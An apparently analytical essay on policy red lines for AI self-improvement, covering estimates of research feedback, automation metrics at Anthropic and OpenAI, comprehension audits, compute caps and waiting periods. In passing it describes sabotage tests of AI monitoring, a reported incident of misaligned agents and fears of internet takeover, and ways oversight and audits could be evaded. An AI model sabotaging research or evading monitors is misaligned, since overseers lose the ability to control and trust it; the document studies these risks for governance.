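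In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assess how close present systems are to self-sustaining improvement. They estimate that making training methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For improvement to sustain itself, those points must raise research productivity by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI may hardly have helped with research. If staff now produce four times as much, each point has added about 9%, which is about 0.6 of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high.

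However, 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 15% in total and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it does not do so with the latest models.

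### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. A company that added a million agents would still have the same number of chips to run their experiments on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. In Tadepalli's earlier model of Anthropic, ten times as much labour with no extra computing makes progress on methods about 3.5 times faster. If labour could not substitute for experiments at all, the extra agents would not speed up progress.

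New methods may also need larger training runs to produce gains. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If this difference is a permanent feature of AI, a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep inventing better methods but gain less and less from them.

One reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more agents. Genewein and colleagues suggest that better AI could also choose better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. Researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale mainly because their companies kept buying chips, and with a fixed supply they would look for other methods. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power, although that loop is slower and no longer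 involves only software.

The first reply works only if experiments don't have to grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the models, but nobody yet knows whether they must. Tadepalli's simulations leave out experimental computing, so the 49% depends on the assumption that it will not be the bottleneck. The objection is a strong argument against an explosion on a fixed supply of chips, but a weaker one against an explosion at the companies a red line would cover, because their supply is growing very fast.

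### Other reasons the loop may not close

Even with plenty of chips, AI may speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software running at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which AI could make twice as fast but no faster. A company could go through several such spurts, each looking like the start of an explosion, while harder problems such as designing new architectures limit overall progress.

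Data could have a similar effect. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' view that AI research should be the easiest field to automate first, because AI can most easily generate its own training data there. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. R could therefore rise above 1 for skills that help AI research without a matching acceleration elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues add that the loop needs tests that remain reliable once models exceed human ability, and that nobody knows how to produce them quickly enough.

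There is also some direct evidence of weakness. MIT Technology Review reports that in the NeurIPS experiment Salvaggio cites, the human authors rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 produced. But two papers are a very small sample, and the AI worked without a company's staff.

The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the claim that growth in intelligence will accelerate from the claim that this will cause a break in human history. An R above 1 would support only the first claim, because the acceleration might be brief or limited to a few skills. This is a good reason not to treat R = 1 as the start of a catastrophe, but a red line could still sensibly require precautions at that point.

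### Whether anyone could measure it in time

To estimate R, an outside body would need to know how much a better model adds to later research, how much of that reaches the next model, and how quickly research is getting harder. A benchmark chart isn't enough, because progress can be rapid whether R is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Tadepalli's results suggest starting with efficiency, because knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

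A randomised trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues recommend would be more direct. A company could give a new model to half its research teams and leave the others with the old one. If the new model scored three points higher, the teams using it would need to do roughly 50% more research to meet the 15% threshold. The company would have to count useful discoveries rather than lines of code, which can increase without improving the next model. Judging discoveries takes months, and by then the company might have a newer model with a different R. It would also have to withhold its best tool from half its researchers, which no company in a close race would do willingly.

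The existing estimates also rely on steady growth, which AI is already disrupting. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. More fundamentally, Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, since returns may rise or fall later. The measurements are also rough, and small differences near the threshold lead to very different futures.

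A regulator doesn't need to predict the whole future, though, and if R only just passes 1, there is some time to react. At an R of 1.05, a lead grows by at most 5% a round. The greater danger is that one new model raises a company's R from 0.8 to 1.3 while everyone is still analysing the previous model. Estimates of R could easily be wrong by 0.3, so a regulator who waited for clear proof that it had passed 1 would probably act too late. The threshold would have to be around 0.7, which would cause some false alarms, and companies would have to supply the data before they came close to it. They currently publish too little for an outsider to tell an R of 0.7 from an R of 1.

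## Lines set by how much of the work AI does and how well staff understand it

An outsider would need data that companies keep private to tell whether improvement sustains itself. Companies are more open about how much of their work AI does, which they can measure from ordinary records such as code and agent logs. A red line could limit that share, for example by requiring a company to halt once AI does more than half of its research. Another could require a halt once staff no longer understand what their agents have built.

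### Ways to measure automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026. (The paper is separate from the one on intelligence explosions by Chan, Winter and colleagues.) Their central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap from both sides, because agents produce more work to check and companies may keep fewer people to check it. It can also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and can help with the checking. These are the metrics most relevant to a red line:

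| Metric | What the company records | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Activities on researchers' screens, sorted by software | A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents and checking their output | Misses thinking away from the screen; a change of priorities can look like automation |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Machines taking over from staff | Larger training runs also raise it |
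| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Less need for people, and fewer people available for oversight | Can keep rising until automation is nearly complete |
| High-stakes decisions | A survey after decisions such as launching a training run | Whether AI supplied the options or the recommendation | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Where the company has given up review | Covers what AI may do, which can differ from what it does |
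| Oversight retrospectives | Faults in a sample of AI's work, and who had reviewed it | Whether checking keeps up with output | Leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Sabotage tests | How often monitoring catches an AI that testers told to sabotage research | How good the company's safeguards are | Doesn't measure whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |

Capital share is easy to calculate, but it can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computing, which makes capital's share 80%. If it doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 89% even if its staff work exactly as before. A big pay rise for researchers would lower the share again, even if agents were taking over much of the work. Headcount is also a poor warning sign, because until agents can do everything, they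 make each remaining person more valuable, so a company may keep hiring while it automates.

An oversight retrospective comes closest to measuring the gap between the oversight that agents' work needs and the oversight it gets. A company might take a random sample of 500 code changes written by agents and record who reviewed each one, which had faults, and how long the faults took to appear. If people reviewed as thoroughly as the year before but twice as many changes were faulty, the agents' work would need more oversight than it was getting. The result arrives late, though, because some faults take months to appear, and a mistake in the analysis of an experiment may never be found.

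Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. It would be a significant concern, for example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while faults in its work became more common. Because several of the metrics would reveal a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would help a government follow the trend, but they can't show which company has crossed a line. For now, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

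### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this count conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the rest includes automatically generated code that nobody typed. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

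The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, and Claude, with a share of more than 80%, would have written over 640 of them. That leaves up to 160 lines from other sources, compared with 100 in total two years earlier. Much of the remainder may be automatically generated, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. But Claude's share alone isn't enough to tell whether AI is replacing people's work or adding a great deal on top of it.

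The work AI adds may not be worth much. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic's August risk report is consistent with this guess. It put the speedup of the company's research below a factor of 2, even though Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

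In Anthropic's survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times the output with AI. The survey covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which keeps out low-value extras but also excludes useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A reader of Redwood Research's blog similarly objected that measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" leaves out how AI changes the work a company takes on. Anthropic thinks the survey's median was too high, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the question.

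In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a scale devised by Epoch AI. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and none was fully autonomous.

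This is a better basis for a red line than lines of code, because it also covers experiments and analysis. But Anthropic runs the index and uses its own model to do the rating. The result also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If a list splits programming into fifty tasks and counts choosing a research direction as one, AI's share will be large unless somebody weights the tasks by importance.

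By OpenAI's count, its agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked until June 2026, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Ranked by agent use, the median member of the research staff used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Staff who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours because agents could answer the questions.

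OpenAI warns that some of these figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than they do. It still wants companies to be required to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

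The choice of unit matters more than the exact threshold. OpenAI's agents account for about three quarters of all working time (3.1 of every 4.1 days), although an agent may do a day's work in minutes or run for hours and achieve nothing. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it entirely alone. If lawmakers set a line at 50%, Anthropic would be far past it measured by merged code and well short of it measured by the work Claude leads.

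### Code and decisions

AI can write all the code for a task while a person decides what is worth working on. For example, an engineer can ask in one sentence for a faster way to load training data and get back 2,000 lines of code. AI could also write no code but choose which of two designs goes into the next large training run, and that choice would matter far more. At Anthropic, people still supply the goals, and at Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still need a human to steer or contribute.

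The minimal share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because OpenAI measures output in tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces). A recommendation to launch a training run fits into a sentence, while the code to carry it out may fill hundreds of pages, so planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents made every plan. The record of human interventions is more informative. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the rest, agents finished half a day's work or more without any correction.

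The survey of high-stakes decisions looks like the most useful measure of AI's share of the work for setting a red line. A company launches few large training runs, so it could record for each one whether AI supplied the options, whether AI recommended one of them, and how much people changed the recommendation. The line might be crossed when staff adopt AI's advice without significant change nine times out of ten. Staff could evade the line by making trivial changes. A company would also cross it if its staff fully understood the advice and agreed with it.

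A complete record of the big decisions would still miss the small ones that agents make as they write code, such as what a program should do when data is missing, because nobody submits these for approval. A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that AI is running the company's research, but better evidence that the research contains choices nobody on the staff knows about.

### Comprehension audits

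Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether staff know about such choices. They argue that measures of automation don't give a company a clear stopping point, because nobody can say what level of automation makes the risk excessive. But if the people responsible for a piece of research can't explain it, they argue, their approval is meaningless at any level of automation, and the work should stop until they can. The Beijing statement demands human approval and assistance, and the audits would help ensure that the people providing them understand the work.

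A drafter can always pick a number, as Anthropic did with its factor of 2, and even an arbitrary number sets a stopping point. But a company that learns AI is leading 60% of its work may have nothing wrong with it, whereas a failed audit reveals a problem that somebody can fix.

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, work inside it for months, and know the subject as well as the company's own experts. They would examine finished pieces of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns, each of which may have involved hundreds of agent runs. They would choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that merges three times as much code while its reviewers comment less. They would study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice with the people who directed it and accepted the results.

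The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and how and why they made their choices, and they must know the findings and analysis well. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important aspect. Staff don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the industry can.

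A team fails if it has a serious gap in its understanding of an important part of the work, or if its understanding is generally poor. The team must pause development of that work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. A team with smaller gaps passes on the condition that it closes them by a deadline. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline for a failure, which gives them less reason to bluff.

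Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two invented cases. In the first, agents have written about 70% of a program that tries out many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best result to other teams. Staff reviewed every change, and the automatic checks found no problems. The team leader tells the auditors that the program ignores runs that stop early. In fact, it gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

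In the second case, an engineer got a strange benchmark result, reran the test on a different machine, and reported the new result without finding the cause. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result, but knows what happened and what remains unexplained, so the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. An audit would therefore fail people who don't know what their agents did, but pass people who knowingly did poor science. Bodkin and colleagues chose this deliberately, because teams that can fail for any mistake have a reason to hide their doubts. However, this choice makes a pass rather weak evidence that the work is safe.

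### Signs that understanding is slipping

The best data so far come from public code. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before agents were in common use, with the months up to June 2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The median regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code in the later period.

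Multiplying the two gives about the same total number of comments as before, or slightly more. This is only a rough check because the figures cover different groups, but it suggests that reviewers are working about as hard as before while covering nearly three times as much code. These numbers support Bodkin and colleagues' expectation that the volume of AI's output will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They don't prove that anyone understands the code less well, and a frontier developer may review its private code more carefully.

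Most of the evidence from inside the companies comes from remarks by staff. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little of the agents' work people could read. IT之家 reports that automatic systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but people can't learn much about a company's research by reading one in every 2,000 flagged records.

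### Cost and sample size

A trial of comprehension audits would cost a frontier developer very little. Bodkin and colleagues propose 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. These figures exclude the work of giving the auditors access. Finding suitable auditors would be harder than funding the trial, because they need the same skills as the researchers whom the companies are competing to hire.

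The larger burden would come between audits. To be ready at short notice, staff would have to understand their agents' work when they approved it. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 would have to spend much more time reading or merge less. Slowing people down is part of the purpose, but it's also the main reason for a company in a close race to refuse. The trial would impose no binding restrictions, which avoids this problem but means it would not show whether a company would stop.

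If a tenth of a company's work would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²²). If only a twentieth would fail, it takes 45 audits to have the same chance. Measuring how common failures are is much harder. If two of the 22 audits ended in failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%, which could mean that one team has a problem or that the company is losing track of its own research.

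Bodkin and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for escalation to each company's safety framework. Their stopping point is therefore clear for a single piece of work but vague for a whole company, and a red line on RSI has to apply at that level. Their objection to other metrics also applies to their own failure rate. A law could fix the number of failures that triggers a general halt, but that number would be as arbitrary as any other threshold.

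### Gaming the audit

The obvious way for staff to cheat is to cram before the audit. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions, which exposed the team in the first invented case. Auditors must also look for evidence that staff understood the work when they approved it. They would rely partly on documents from that time, but an agent can write convincing notes on every decision even if no one reads them.

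A company might also assign one engineer on each team mainly to study what the agents do and explain it to auditors. If that engineer had a real part in the work, the team could pass while everyone else understood very little. It isn't clear that this would be cheating, because one person who understands the work may be enough to catch a fault if that person has the power to stop the work.

Auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient, and companies could gradually weaken the audits under competitive pressure. Confidentiality would make either problem hard to see from outside. As with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, the public might learn the conclusion (here, a team's grade) without most of the evidence for it. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest remedy is a law that requires outside audits and prevents the company from choosing its auditor.

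Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but neither company has promised to let outsiders test what its staff understand.

### The limits of human expertise

Auditors don't ask staff to explain why a large trained model behaves as it does, because nobody fully can. This exemption is unavoidable, but it covers much of what people fear from RSI. A team could explain every step of a new training method without knowing that the resulting model had aims they never intended. The standard for the questions auditors do ask is also relative, since staff need only match the understanding that prevails in the industry. If the whole field came to rely on agents and understood less, the standard would fall too.

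This could happen gradually. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI's help understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned it without AI. Many of today's senior researchers trained before AI agents existed, and their replacements may not understand the work as deeply. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving a team two months to regain its understanding after an expert leaves, which assumes that someone can still acquire it.

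A harder problem would arise if agents made discoveries that no expert could follow, which Chan and colleagues suggest could happen if the discoveries relied on new mathematics. The auditors could not judge the answers either, and honest auditors would have to stop the work until people caught up. Bodkin and colleagues accept this consequence. They want human oversight to remain compulsory unless there is a strong safety case for doing without it, and they don't think review by other AI systems is an adequate substitute at present. The rule would then be strictest when AI's research was most valuable, which is also when companies would press hardest for an exemption.

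An audit would do less to limit the speed of AI progress if agents became very good at explaining their work. Staff could then understand each change quickly and approve many more of them, so a company could pass every audit while its progress became several times faster.

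## Limits on computing power, research activities and early use of new models

A company can pass every audit of what its staff understand and still move dangerously fast. Some proposals would therefore restrict what developers may do, regardless of their staff's understanding or their models' capabilities. They would cap the computing power used for training or experiments, ban certain kinds of research, or keep a new model out of research for its first weeks or months. Inspectors can count chips and days far more easily than anyone can judge a model's research ability. However, a company will put more effort into whatever the rule doesn't restrict.

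### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

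| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

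The chip rule supports the training rules. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the lower threshold, but evading the upper one would be impractical.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start. Training compute is therefore a leading indicator, whereas an acceleration factor becomes clear only after months of faster progress.

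By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the prohibition's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, among them the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap dozens of large warships. Because every frontier developer has already crossed the line, it can't serve as a warning. It amounts to an immediate halt, which Scher and colleagues openly want and think may have to last for decades. They would consider lifting it after alignment researchers had built up a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked.

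A training cap also leaves companies free to run the models they already have. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues were not very worried about this because existing models did not seem able to contribute substantially to superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive monitoring. A year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a cap on training is probably no longer enough.

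### How better methods erode a fixed cap

Better methods let a developer get more out of the same amount of computing. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gives an example in an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. If a model takes 100 units of computing to train, a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

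Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²³ next year. In a little over four years it would take less than 10²², and a developer could train it without asking permission. The chip rule would weaken in the same way. To stay equally strict, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after a year and to one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor them.

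These figures hold only if research continues at its old pace. If methods improved two and a half times as fast, which Cotra thinks is roughly what it would take to double overall progress, the four years would shrink to about 20 months, so RSI would weaken the cap meant to prevent it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of progress.

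The drafts show how a fixed compute limit can become outdated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 proposal, set its moratorium at 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI chose the same figure two years later. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size would have achieved about nine times as much by then, so MIRI would have needed a cap of about 10²³ FLOP to be as strict. MIRI's draft also begins oversight at 10²² FLOP, ten times the 2023 draft's threshold.

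MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If researchers made an advance as large as the transformer and one of the two governments wanted to exploit it, that government could veto the lower threshold, and the looser one would return after thirty days. The treaty could instead cut the threshold to a third of its level each year unless both governments agreed to skip a cut.

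A cap on training can also lead to rapid progress after it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the cap ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been. MIRI's draft partly addresses this risk by letting the council limit chip production, so that a country can't leave the treaty with an enormous stockpile. A country could also catch up with methods its researchers had developed in the meantime, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too.

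### Bans on research

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or banned, meaning nobody may fund, host, teach or publish it.

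Such a ban would affect RSI more directly than a training cap, because it forbids the search for better methods, whether by people or agents. It would also forbid much of what frontier developers do every day. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that progress comes from both computing and methods, so limiting only one lets capabilities keep rising through the other. This argument is persuasive if the aim is a halt lasting decades. It is weaker for a pause of a few months, because a fixed cap loses relatively little of its effect in that time.

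Inspectors would check compliance by reading the code of every monitored training run and allowing only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done illegal research. Governments would also interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations of particular concern. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

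Automated AI research undermines that argument. If one developer's computers could do the work of millions of researchers, a government that wanted to cheat would need hidden chips and a capable model, but hardly any experts for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also have to find out what AI agents in the monitored data centres were working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

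The campaign group ControlAI proposes a more targeted ban in *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its rules forbids AIs from improving other AIs. A critic objected that this rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The drafters replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. This exempts much ordinary software. But developers make language models through optimisation, so the rule would still seem to prohibit agents from writing training code, which they now do at every leading company.

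### Limiting the computing power used for research

A less drastic option is to limit the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety. A cap would shift any computing power above the limit towards serving customers and safety work.

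Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop, roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

Under the model of research that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its total computing power and kept the same amount of labour would improve its methods about half as fast. The slowdown would probably be greater in practice, because research agents run on the same computers and would also have to fit under the cap.

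However, a percentage cap works poorly for a company that keeps buying chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If its computing power grew as fast, 15% of next year's total would equal 60% of this year's, which is nearly what the company in the example uses for research now. To keep research computing from growing, the percentage would have to fall every year or the cap would have to be an absolute amount.

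Limiting the growth of computing power could slow AI progress without a cap on any single training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete as depending on computing power and on better methods, which come from experiments. In the model, if computing power grows at half its usual rate, so does task length. A horizon that now doubles every four months would double every eight, and would grow less than threefold in a year instead of eightfold. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the main case a red line on RSI is meant to address. If agents can find better methods without many more experiments, slower growth in computing power will delay progress less than the model predicts.

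An auditor would also have to separate capabilities research from everything else. A company could classify an experiment on instruction-following as safety work, even though the result would also make the model more useful. METR planned to check how Anthropic made this distinction, which would have been a useful trial, but Anthropic dropped the check.

### Amodei's speed limit

Waiting periods affect a different step, when a new model begins to help with research. Their most prominent supporter is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents,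 just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

When researchers first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are far better subjects for research. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

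To gain that time, the September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the limit more concrete by including a legal speed limit among its five principles for legislation. The essay treats RSI as a spectrum from routine AI assistance to full RSI. To draw a line between the two, the law would require a company that develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

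Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company may still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls the wait an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

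The effect of a wait depends on the generation time, which is the time from one improved model to the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that research stops completely during the wait.

| Wait | A 180-day generation becomes | Generations a year | A 30-day generation becomes | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 2.0 | 30 days | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 194 days | 1.9 | 44 days | 8.3 |
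| 60 days | 240 days | 1.5 | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 270 days | 1.4 | 120 days | 3.0 |

When generations are long, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only 8% to each cycle. With 30-day generations, it adds nearly half, and a 90-day wait makes each cycle four times as long. Even if agents could produce a successor instantly, a company could complete only about 26 generations a year with the 14-day wait and four with the 90-day wait. A waiting period therefore slows a company only a little today, but would slow it much more if the loop sped up. This is an advantage over a fixed cap on training, which gets weaker as research accelerates.

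### When the clock starts and what it blocks

A loosely drafted law could let a company avoid much of the wait. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint can be almost as good as the finished model. If the waiting period starts when training ends, staff could use a late checkpoint in their research for weeks before then. The company could also keep refining a model and never declare it finished.

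annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way round this. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the clock would start for that checkpoint when the auditor received it. Until the time was up, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would need to rise if newer models had faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when one agent works for a long time.

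The proposal also deals with a company that improves its models in small steps. Suppose the rule covers any model that improves by at least five points on some index, and a company builds five models in a row, each one point better than the last. If the rule compares each model with its immediate predecessor, it covers none of them. But annawang's version compares each model with the last one that completed its waiting period, so it covers the fifth. Someone still has to measure those points, so a waiting period doesn't entirely avoid judging how capable a model is.

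Amodei's wording restricts use by purpose. An agent that spends the 14 days making Anthropic's computers more secure is doing permitted work, but might also fix faults that slow down training. Allowing only safety tests is much easier to enforce, because the auditor does not have to work out why an agent did something. But the company then cannot use its best model to strengthen its own defences, so annawang would let the auditor release a checkpoint early in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

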